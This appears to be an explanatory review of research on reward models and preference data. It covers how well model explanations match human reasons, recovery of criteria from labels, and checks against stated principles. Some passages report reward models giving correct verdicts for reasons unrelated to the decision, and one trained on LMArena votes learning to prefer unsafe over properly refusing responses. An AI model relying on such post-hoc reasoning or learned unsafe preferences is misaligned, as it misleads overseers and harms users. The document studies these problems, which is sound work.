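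The third row shows how much the choice of principle matters. The researchers picked a principle for each category of question, and using a single one throughout lowered the JudgeBench score by more than five points. Some of their choices are hard to explain. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions they used "ethical compliance", which scored 74.5, compared with 69.4 for "accuracy of information". Ethics has little to do with whether a logical deduction is correct, so the model may be responding to some feature of the wording other than its meaning.

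To test whether the model follows the principle it is given, they built PrincipleBench from 487 cases in which three annotators agreed that one response satisfied a principle and the other didn't. The faster model scored 91.6 per cent, but the Bradley–Terry model, which cannot take a principle as input, scored 89.5 per cent. The response that satisfied the principle was evidently almost always the better one overall, so the scores are little evidence of how the model behaves when a user asks for one quality at the expense of another. Pairs like the warfarin one, in which one response is more accurate and the other is warmer, would be a harder test.

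Like Sparrow's rules, the yes-or-no data omits how much each principle should count, so a user who wants both accuracy and warmth has to choose how to weight the two scores.

### When the verdict matches and the reasons differ

A generative reward model writes an explanation before giving its verdict, so developers can check its reasons as well as its choices. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure rationale consistency, which is how many of the reasons people gave also appear in the model's explanation.

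The test uses 1,000 pairs on which people had written comments. GPT-5 split the comments on each pair into three to seven separate reasons. The model under test gives five reasons and a verdict for each pair, and another language model matches its reasons to the human ones, scoring each match from 0 to 1. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single vague remark cannot count several times. Rationale consistency is the total score of the best set of matches divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all pairs.

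One prompt asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. Annotators preferred response B and gave four reasons, including that A never named the game and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The reasons from o3 matched three of the annotators' four, for a score of 75 per cent, while those from o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which stated that the advertisements were under 100 characters, but did not check their length.

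Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. Even the best of the 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict with poor reasons "deceptive alignment", but the term usually describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and these experiments provide no evidence of such pretence.

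A score of 0.4 may also understate the quality of the model's reasons. GPT-5 divided up the comments under instructions to keep specific faults and remove subjective remarks, so if someone chose an answer for its kindness, her reason might be missing from the list, and a model that cited kindness would get no credit. People also differ a good deal in what they mention, so a model that misses a human reason may have found another good one. When RLBFF processed comments from the same HelpSteer3 project, fewer than one principle in ten passed all its filters, mostly because the other annotators had not named anything similar.

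Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give a stronger reason to care about explanations. They compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which chose the correct response in 74.7 and 74.1 per cent of pairs from HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro then judged whether the explanation for each correct verdict captured the decisive points of a reference explanation. The share of correct verdicts that failed this check, which they call spurious correctness, was 59.0 per cent for RRM-32B and 40.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

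They next used each reward model to train the same language model, Qwen3-8B. Reward rose steadily in both cases, but the language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to expect this, and might even have picked RRM-32B. The two reward models may differ in many ways besides their explanations, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that bad reasons caused the decline.

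### Rewarding a matching explanation

Both teams went on to reward the explanation during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues use average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for relevant results near the top of a list:

R_rationale = (sum of P@k over every position k with a matching reason) / (number of human reasons)

P@k is the share of the model's first k reasons that match a human one. Suppose annotators gave two reasons for the warfarin pair: B is wrong about the danger, and A suggests asking a pharmacist. A model lists three: B is wrong about the danger, A is shorter, and A suggests asking a pharmacist. The first and third match, so the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If the model had put brevity first, the matches would be second and third, and the reward would fall to 0.58.

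The final reward multiplies this by the outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

R_final = R_rationale × R_outcome

A model gets no reward if it chooses A but gives brevity as its only reason, or if it gives excellent reasons but then chooses B. The reasons used for training came from people's comments in HelpSteer3, which a language model again divided into points.

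Qwen3-30B-A3B trained with this combined reward scored 87.1 on RM-Bench and 82.0 on JudgeBench, slightly above RLBFF's scores. Rewarding only the verdict gave 84.9 and 75.7. It also lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, which a different group of annotators judged, the combined reward raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, so most of the improvement did not carry over to this new kind of text.

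The researchers then trained a language model with each reward model and tested both on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests. On creative writing, the model trained with the combined reward scored 69.1, and the one trained with the verdict-only reward scored 62.0. On the other prompts, they scored 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping margins of error.

R-Align uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if the model's verdict is correct and a judge finds that its explanation captures the decisive points of the reference, and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes and used each to train Qwen3-8B, which averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before this training.

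| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with a failed explanation | Average score of the trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

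R-Align led to the best language model at both sizes, but the gains were mostly in general conversation. With the smaller reward model, the language model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

Lai and colleagues also report that the share of pairs on which a reward model gives both a correct verdict and an acceptable explanation predicts how good the language model it trains will be. On HelpSteer3 the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. This result appears to rest on only seven reward models, including RRM-32B, whose collapse could account for much of it. The table also includes a counterexample, in which training the 14B model on verdicts alone made its explanations worse, yet the language model it trained scored slightly higher than before.

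### Reasons written after the fact

Most of the explanations that R-Align treats as correct came from a language model. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged comments by several people into one text. The other datasets contained only labels, so Gemini was given each pair with its label and had to explain why the preferred response was better. Its instructions ranked accuracy and following the user's request above style. If the responses had no important difference, it had to "explain how minor factors (tone, brevity, formatting) justify the GT [ground truth] label".

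Gemini would therefore produce a justification for any label, including a mistaken one. If a careless annotator had marked response B as preferred in the warfarin pair, Gemini would have had to explain why the dangerous answer was better. If annotators had chosen A because it was short, Gemini would probably have given its accuracy as the reason. A reward model trained on that explanation would learn a sensible criterion, but the criterion would come from the researchers' prompt and Gemini's judgement, not from the annotators.

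*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just et al., 2024) also uses a language model to write a reason for each existing label. It then trains another language model to produce that reason as well as to favour the preferred response. This can speed up learning, which makes sense because a paragraph contains far more information than a single choice. But the extra information is the first model's guess at why the annotator made that choice. The guess may be good, particularly when a response contains a mathematical error that anyone could verify, and poor when some annotators disliked a joke.

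The source of the reference also affects how good a model's reasons appear to be. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the best models recovered only about 40 per cent of people's points. In R-Align, GPT-5 with reasoning turned on passed the check on 88 per cent of its correct verdicts for HelpSteer3 pairs. These figures are not directly comparable, because capturing the decisive points of a summary is easier than matching every item on a list. But a language model may also match a summary more easily when another language model wrote it. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations unsurprisingly scored best in the R-Align test, since it also wrote the references and judged the matches.

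Lai and colleagues accept that a preference can have more than one valid explanation, but they think this matters little in practice because advanced models rarely miss the reference. But this result shows that advanced models agree with one another, which could be because they learned similar ideas of a good answer from similar text.

A developer can reasonably train a reward model on model-written reasons after checking that the reasons express the intended criteria. The data record should name the model that wrote them, as with the model-written criteria in *Omni-Reward*, and should also include the prompt.

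### Whether the explanation causes the score

A reward model may list exactly the reasons people gave and still have reached its verdict in some other way. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that rewarding only the verdict made the model more accurate but its explanations worse, while rewarding only the explanation led to verdicts that contradicted the reasons it gave.

They also sorted the reasons by type. Before training, 18 per cent of the reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. After training on verdicts alone, 62 per cent did, which suggests to the researchers that the model often chose a response first and then found something to praise in it. With the combined reward, the figure fell to 0.05 per cent. The model may have started comparing the responses before deciding, or it may have learned only to phrase its reasons as comparisons.

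There is some indirect evidence that the explanations affect the verdicts. The model writes each explanation before its verdict, so the explanation can influence it, and rewarding the explanations made verdicts on JudgeBench more accurate by six points for one model and nine for the other. But the training might have improved the explanations and the verdicts separately, for instance by making the model more sensitive to factual errors in general.

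ReCouPLe and the faster version of RLBFF avoid part of this problem because they generate no explanation. In ReCouPLe, a developer can calculate r∥ and r⊥ for any pair and see how much of the gap lies along the direction of a stated reason. The calculation can't establish whether that direction represents size, so the tests with swapped colours are necessary. With RLBFF, a developer can change the principle and see whether the score changes, although a "Yes" for accuracy could still depend partly on length.

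The most direct way to test whether a generative reward model's explanation determines its verdict is to edit the explanation. A developer could take the model's reasons for preferring response A, replace "B is wrong about the danger" with "B is a little wordy", and have the model continue to a verdict. If the verdict and the model's confidence in it stay the same however the developer edits the reasons, the reasons are not producing the verdict. The developer could also leave the explanation alone and edit the responses. Deleting A's warning about bleeding should make the model much less likely to choose A, and adding a paragraph of harmless padding should make almost no difference. Rationale consistency and spurious correctness can't replace either test, because both metrics compare the explanation with a reference text, not with whatever determined the score.

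## Recovering criteria from existing preference data

Most preference datasets don't record the reasons for each choice, so an auditor has to infer the criteria from the choices themselves. One way is to have a language model read labelled pairs and propose principles that would explain them. Another is to identify how the responses in a dataset tend to differ, then measure which differences predict the label. Both methods produce a list of candidate criteria, so they can find ones that an audit limited to a given list would miss.

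### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and has a language model turn them into labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the process backwards. They start with the labels and look for a constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

agreement(original labels, labels from a language model that follows c)

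Agreement is the share of original labels that the model reproduces. This share is also called reconstruction accuracy, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The method has five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads one pair with its label and suggests short rules that might explain the choice. It does this twice, and the second prompt claims that the annotator was looking for bad responses. One prompt alone tended not to produce rules for both good and bad qualities.
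2. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that rules with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm then groups the similar rules.
3. **Deduplicate.** The method picks one rule at random from each group.
4. **Test.** For every pair in the data, a language model decides whether each rule favours the first response, favours the second or does not apply.
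5. **Filter.** The method drops rules that apply to less than 10 per cent of pairs. It ranks the others by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones, and keeps the top few, usually five.

If response A is marked as preferred in the warfarin pair, the model might propose "select the response that warns about drug interactions", "select the shorter response" and "select the plainer response". The fourth step chooses among these rules by checking which ones also predict the labels on other pairs. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the last two steps and picked rules at random, accuracy on one dataset fell from 66 to 41 per cent.

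### How well constitutions reproduce labels

The researchers scored a finished constitution by having a language model use it to label pairs. They compared the results with those of a model that chose the better response without a constitution.

| Data | Without constitution | With constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary preferences, such as cats over dogs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary preferences, such as truth over falsehood | 100.0% | 92.2% |
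| Ordinary preferences, reversed | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval, human labels | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, human labels reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The first three rows use artificial datasets of 30 pairs, labelled by GPT-3.5-Turbo. AlpacaEval has 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. For the last two rows, the researchers extracted constitutions from 65 of these pairs and tested them with GPT-4o on another 65.

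The reversed labels are the best test of the constitution because they conflict with the model's own preferences, so the model could reach 66.4 per cent only by using information from the constitution. On the original AlpacaEval labels, the model did slightly worse with the constitution than without it, so its score of 68.5 per cent there is weak evidence about the constitution. Findeis and colleagues accept that their score is least useful when the model already shares the annotators' preferences.

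An unrelated constitution is a good control for measuring how much the content of an extracted constitution matters. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) tested one on Anthropic's harmlessness data, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs. It reproduced 56.6 per cent of labels, while the constitution extracted from the data reproduced 60.65 per cent, so the extracted content added only about four percentage points.

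Henneking and Beger also found that many rules fitted only the pair they came from, such as one favouring responses that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. To improve the method, they asked the model for more general rules and took the most central rule from each cluster instead of a random one. A second version also grouped similar pairs before proposing rules. Accuracy rose from 71.2 to 76.2 per cent on UltraFeedback pairs whose ratings differed widely, but by only 0.1 points on the harmlessness data. Responses in that dataset often differ only subtly, which Henneking and Beger think makes choosing between them hard for people too.

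### Looking for biases

A constitution can be useful to an auditor even if it reproduces few labels, because a single surprising rule may be worth investigating. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 rules from 1,000 pairs, picked out those that suggested a bias, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs from the AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena datasets. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one.

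A rule favouring responses that are "overly lengthy" matched 57 per cent of Chatbot Arena's labels and 58 per cent of PRISM's. A rule favouring numbered lists applied to only about one AlpacaEval pair in eight, but matched the labels on 73 per cent of those pairs. Some rules agreed with most of the relevant choices in one dataset and disagreed with most in another. A rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58 per cent of the relevant choices in PRISM but 41 per cent in Chatbot Arena.

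The data may be biased even if the constitution shows no bias. The method can find a bias only if a language model proposes it and it survives the filter, and a bias that affects a few hundred pairs in a large dataset may do neither.

Explanations of group differences need particular care. PRISM found that people born in one region liked the model Mistral-7b more than other participants did. A constitution extracted from 30 of that group's choices raised accuracy on the same choices from 58 to 77 per cent, and suggested that the group liked concise answers. The constitution was not tested on separate data, so this explanation is only a hypothesis about those 30 choices. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice, and their software displays a caution with every constitution.

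### Finding differences before looking at the labels

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (ICLR 2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues first find how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, without using the preference labels. They do not ask a language model to guess why someone chose a response.

An embedding model turns each response in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. The result represents the difference between the responses, but people can't interpret it because no single number stands for "friendlier" or "uses bullet points".

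A sparse autoencoder makes this difference between the two responses readable. An autoencoder is a neural network that converts its input into another set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. It is sparse if most of those numbers must be zero for any given input. Here there are 32 numbers, called features, and about four are nonzero for each pair. To rebuild thousands of differences from so few features, each feature has to capture a pattern that recurs across pairs. One feature might be strongly positive when the first response uses emojis and the second doesn't, strongly negative in the opposite case, and zero when neither uses them.

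GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strong and describing what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times, using different pairs each time. A second model then uses each description to mark 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description whose marks best match the feature's values. They discard a feature if even its best description doesn't match reliably. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remained.

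Only now do the labels enter. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. If β is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature turns an even chance of winning into about 60 per cent. Including ℓ prevents a feature such as "uses headings" from getting credit merely because responses with headings are longer.

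### What a dataset can measure and what annotators preferred

This order of work separates measurable preferences from expressed ones, which a list of principles does not distinguish. A measurable preference is a way the responses in a dataset differ, so that the labels could show a preference about it. An expressed preference is a difference that predicts the labels. For example, if every answer about warfarin in a dataset warned of bleeding, no number of labels could show whether annotators valued the warning.

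The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets show that the criteria we can recover from preference data depend on the responses participants compared. Both projects told participants to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models. On subjects such as abortion, these responses differed mainly in tone and in whether they answered at all, so PRISM's labels are the better evidence about refusals. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with deliberately diverse values. These differed in content, such as whether they raised social justice or gave practical steps, so its labels are the better evidence about values.

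A developer can check this before paying for labels, because the first two steps need only the responses. If the features don't include a quality that stakeholders care about, the developer can generate more varied responses first.

### Findings across seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to LMArena, Community Alignment, PRISM, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models. The table shows some of the larger effects, measured as the percentage-point change in a response's predicted chance of winning, with length held constant.

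| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 |
| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
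| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Almost all the datasets favored direct answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. For example, flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Developers often combine such datasets, so opposing preferences may cancel out.

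The strongest effect on LMArena was that voters voted against refusals. In the pairs where this feature was largest, the researchers found responses that had properly refused toxic requests, and voters had nearly always chosen the alternative. A reward model trained on LMArena's votes picked the safe response in only 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25 per cent, so it had evidently learned to prefer unsafe responses.

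The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was largest and retrained the reward model. Its safety score rose to 46.2 per cent, and its scores on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the feature identified the pairs responsible for the low safety score. However, the model still failed more than half of the safety questions, and the reversed labels no longer record what LMArena's visitors wanted. That is acceptable if the labels are meant to represent the developer's judgement, but it would make them inaccurate as a record of users' preferences.

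Reversing labels also changes LMArena's chatbot rankings, which are based on these votes. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the same 1,000 labels reversed, the ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### What the features miss

Movva and colleagues compared how well the features and an ordinary reward model predicted annotators' preferences on the same data, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so a short, readable list achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The two were nearly equal on LMArena, at 0.700 and 0.716. On Anthropic's data, the features reached only 0.587 against the reward model's 0.789, which leaves most of the predictable pattern unexplained.

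The method is particularly poor at detecting a preference for accuracy. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a statement is true. In the warfarin pair, the method might detect that one response warns and the other reassures, but it would probably miss that the reassurance is false. It could therefore report that annotators preferred warnings when they were rewarding accuracy.

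The researchers also took ten leading features or principles from each method on each of five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of the 50 features were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. None of those principles captured LMArena's votes for unsafe content. The principles tended to be broader, such as answering the question with specifics, but some still helped predict labels when the researchers combined both lists, so an auditor could reasonably run both methods.

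### From a list of principles to a verdict

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a constitution reproducing two-thirds of the labels only partly summarises how annotators decide, because it does not specify what to do when principles conflict. They divide reconstruction into three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles. An annotator, here always a language model, decides which response each principle favours. An executor combines those decisions into a single label. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that reads the whole constitution and chooses a response, so nobody can see how it settles conflicts.

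An invented constitution for the warfarin pair shows what the executor adds. The last column gives the share of training labels each principle predicts correctly where it applies.

| Principle | Favours | Accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Select the response with accurate safety information | A | 70% |
| Select the warmer response | B | 62% |
| Select the response that explains more | B | 58% |

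B wins a majority vote by two to one. A wins under a priority rule, which follows the most accurate principle that applies. A also wins, by 0.85 to 0.81, if each vote is weighted by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the principle's accuracy, but it would lose if the first principle's accuracy were 69 per cent. A language model might choose A by ranking safety above warmth, which is sensible but isn't in the constitution.

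The priority rule doesn't measure importance either, because it ranks principles by how well they predicted past labels. In a dataset where warmth was the best predictor, it would choose B. If the third principle did not apply, the majority vote would be tied. Clifford and colleagues break ties in favour of the first response, so the label would depend on the order of the responses.

### Testing the executor

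The researchers ran the comparison on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with six language models, using 30 principles each time. They also tested a refined method, ICAI+. The table gives the average share of unseen labels that each executor reproduced.

| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles (ICAI+) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
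| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |

The best result is only about 15 points above chance. No method could reach 100 per cent, because people disagree. But a constitution that gets a third of labels wrong is a rough summary of the data, and an auditor can't rely on it to explain any individual label.

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote gave the same label on 73.4 per cent of pairs. On the other 26.6 per cent, exactly one of them matched the human label. Their overall scores imply that this 26.6 per cent splits into about 15.2 per cent where the language model was right and 11.4 per cent where the majority vote was. When whatever the language model added to the constitution led to a different label, that label was therefore right about 57 per cent of the time, slightly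 better than chance.

A decision tree is a readable way to apply principles because it asks about one at a time, but Clifford and colleagues prove that it needs a huge number of branches to count votes. An exact majority vote over 29 principles requires at least 16,384 endpoints, whereas a priority rule needs only 59. Small trees therefore tend to behave like priority rules, which may be why a single tree did worse than simple voting.

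### One principle, different readers

Two language models can also interpret the same principle differently. When both judged that a principle applied to a pair, their votes on which response it favoured matched in 72.2 per cent of cases. (The paper's summary gives 73.0 per cent, which its tables report for the refined principles.) When a single model voted twice, its votes matched 80.5 per cent of the time.

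Changing models accounts for the gap of about eight points. The larger part of the disagreement appears even with one model, which reversed about a fifth of its own votes. Some of the disagreement between executors is probably also this kind of noise rather than a sign that the constitution is ambiguous. Either way, the lesson for auditors is that a constitution should be published with the names of the models that proposed and applied it, and the votes should be repeated.

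Narrow principles can also seem more accurate in training than they are on new pairs. In one run on AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to 0.4 per cent of the training pairs, or about two out of 520. The principles in that constitution were right 88 per cent of the time on average in training but 59 per cent on new pairs, because a principle that applies to two pairs can easily be right about both by luck. The filter in the original method would have removed principles this narrow, but accuracy on new pairs was much the same when Clifford and colleagues chose principles by the original ranking instead of their own procedure.

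ICAI+ tackles this at the start by testing each proposed principle on up to 100 training pairs and dropping those that rarely apply or predict poorly. If a principle is right about 55 to 65 per cent of the time, a language model rewrites it using examples of where it worked and where it failed. The original method produced principles such as favouring more specific hashtags. One of the refined principles favours the response that follows numerical limits "unless it introduces factual inaccuracies or omits key elements".

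Such exceptions add some of the missing priorities to the constitution, which may explain why a plain majority vote then did almost as well as the language model. Their agreement rose from 73.4 to 78.4 per cent. Refinement did little to fix the other problem, disagreement between different models. They agreed on the votes about as often as before, and slightly less often on whether a principle applied at all.

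Clifford and colleagues suggest using the disagreements to find pairs whose labels the constitution does not determine. If a pair's label changes with the executor or the model, a person should review it before anyone trains on it.

### Why a good predictor need not be the reason

Suppose annotators care only about accuracy and choose the more accurate response 85 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the more accurate response is the longer one in 70 per cent of pairs. The rule "select the longer response" will then match

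0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64

or 64 per cent of the labels, about as many as a whole constitution reproduced in the experiments above. No annotator gave length a thought.

In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability cut a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that annotators were rejecting advice that had nothing to do with the question. For example, one user asked what to wear to a formal event and got a lecture on renting clothes to save resources. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

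Very different constitutions can also fit the same labels almost equally well. Clifford and colleagues extracted two from PRISM using different language models. One favoured understanding the user's concern and staying in character. The other favoured inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. They reproduced 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of the test labels, respectively. This example shows that a good score can't establish which explanation is right. It doesn't show how often such different constitutions score alike, because the researchers picked this pair for its close scores.

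A principle that fits a whole dataset may also be wrong for individual annotators. On average, annotators in the Community Alignment dataset strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of them preferred paragraphs.

An auditor who only wants to anticipate what a reward model might penalise doesn't need to know the annotators' reasons. If mentions of sustainability predict rejection, for example, the model may penalise them whatever the annotators had in mind. But she does need the real reasons to tell whether the labels reflect the stakeholders' intent, or to predict how annotators would judge a new kind of pair.

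### Telling a predictor from a reason

The easiest test uses the labels already in the dataset. In the example with length, the auditor would look only at pairs in which the accurate response is the shorter one. Among those pairs, the length rule matches 15 per cent of labels and accuracy matches 85, so accuracy is clearly the better explanation. This test requires enough such pairs and a reliable way to tell which response is accurate. Adding a control to the regression, as Movva and colleagues do for length, serves a similar purpose, but it can rule out only alternatives that someone has thought to measure.

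Another source is the written explanations that some of Community Alignment's annotators gave for their choices, which the method did not use. A language model judged that 60.4 per cent of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the features active in that pair of responses. With four inactive features picked at random, the figure was 33.3 per cent, so a good many matches happen by chance. The check also ignored direction, so an explanation that praised a response for discussing AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The result is therefore better evidence that the features concern things annotators notice than that they explain the choices. Even a perfect match would leave some doubt, because people can misreport their reasons.

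Datasets with planted reasons, like the artificial ones that Findeis and colleagues built, can show that a method can recover a criterion. Henneking and Beger tried to measure this directly by asking a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how closely extracted constitutions resembled the true one. The best scored 5.4, close to the 5.8 that the true constitution scored when compared with itself. But success on planted reasons doesn't guarantee that the method has found the right criterion in real data, where several reasons overlap.

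The strongest evidence comes from changing one feature and asking annotators to choose again. For sustainability, a developer could write pairs of answers in which only one answer mentions it, and have the same annotators judge some pairs where the topic is irrelevant and others where the user has asked for an environmentally friendly hotel. If they reject the answer that mentions sustainability only when the topic is irrelevant, they were objecting to irrelevance. If they reject it in both cases, they were objecting to the sustainability content itself.

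## Checking labels and reward models against stated principles

An auditor who already has written principles, such as a company's guidelines, can check the labels against them, and then the reward model, without having to infer principles from the labels. But principles often conflict on a pair of responses or don't apply to it, so a label can go against one of them without anyone having made a mistake.

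### Consensus, conflict and indifference

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators to judges. Laws cannot settle every case in advance, so judges have some discretion, but they must give reasons and treat similar cases alike. Annotators also have discretion, but they usually don't have to explain how they used it.

To measure this discretion, the researchers take each pair of responses and ask, for one principle at a time, which response follows it better. The answer can be "neither". Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

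- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

The principles determine the label when there is consensus. When there is a conflict, the annotator has to decide which principle should prevail. When there is indifference, she can choose freely, but no principle on the list can explain her choice.

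A pair's group depends on the list of principles as well as on the pair itself. The warfarin pair is a consensus if the list includes accuracy but not warmth, and a conflict if it includes both. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces indifference but will probably create conflicts, while removing or narrowing principles does the opposite.

They define two measures of how annotators use their discretion:

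arbitrariness = P(label opposes the consensus | the principles are in consensus)

supremacy of c over c′ = P(label sides with c | principles c and c′ disagree)

Both leave out pairs on which the annotator had no preference. The researchers then fit a Bradley–Terry model with principles in place of responses. They give each principle a priority weight w, chosen so that σ(w_c − w_c′) comes as close as possible to the supremacy of c over c′ for all the principles at once. Pairs of principles that conflict more often have more influence on the fit.

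The discrepancy between two annotators is the share of principle pairs that they rank in opposite orders. It is 0 if their rankings match and 1 if one is the reverse of the other. Either annotator can be a reward model or an LLM judge, so an auditor can compare a model's priorities with people's.

### The measures on nine invented pairs

Suppose an auditor has two principles, accuracy and warmth, and one annotator's labels for nine pairs.

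| Pair | Accuracy favours | Warmth favours | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | Conflict, accuracy wins |
| 2 | B | A | B | Conflict, accuracy wins |
| 3 | A | B | A | Conflict, accuracy wins |
| 4 | A | B | B | Conflict, warmth wins |
| 5 | A | A | A | Consensus, followed |
| 6 | B | Neither | B | Consensus, followed |
| 7 | Neither | A | A | Consensus, followed |
| 8 | Neither | B | A | Consensus, opposed |
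| 9 | Neither | Neither | B | Indifference |

The principles are in consensus on pairs 5 to 8, and one of those four pairs' labels goes against it, so arbitrariness is 25 per cent. The labels favour accuracy in three of the four conflicts, so its supremacy over warmth is 0.75. Because there are only two principles, their weights differ by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Pair 9 affects neither measure.

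Discrepancy is more informative with at least three principles. If the annotator ranks accuracy first, warmth second and brevity third, and a reward model swaps the last two, they disagree on one of the three pairs of principles, so the discrepancy is 0.33.

A consensus can be weak, as in pair 8, where warmth was the only listed principle that favoured either response. If an annotator chose A for protecting someone's privacy, that choice would count as arbitrary only because privacy was not on the list.

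### Results on two safety datasets

Buyl and colleagues used 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drafted a constitution with public input. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair better followed each principle. It judged every pair with the responses in both orders, and the researchers dropped cases where the order changed its answer.

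The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. Where the principles agreed, human labels went against them on 28.9 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs and 14.4 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. The table compares the human labels with models, and its last two columns give each model's discrepancy with those labels.

| Source of the choices | Opposed consensus, HH-RLHF | Opposed consensus, PKU | Discrepancy, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy, PKU |
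|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model | 21.0% | 18.3% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
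| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The first two reward models, which the researchers trained on each dataset, opposed the consensus less often than their training labels did. We would expect this if some of the annotators' departures from it were random errors, because such errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. These models also ranked the principles much as the annotators did.

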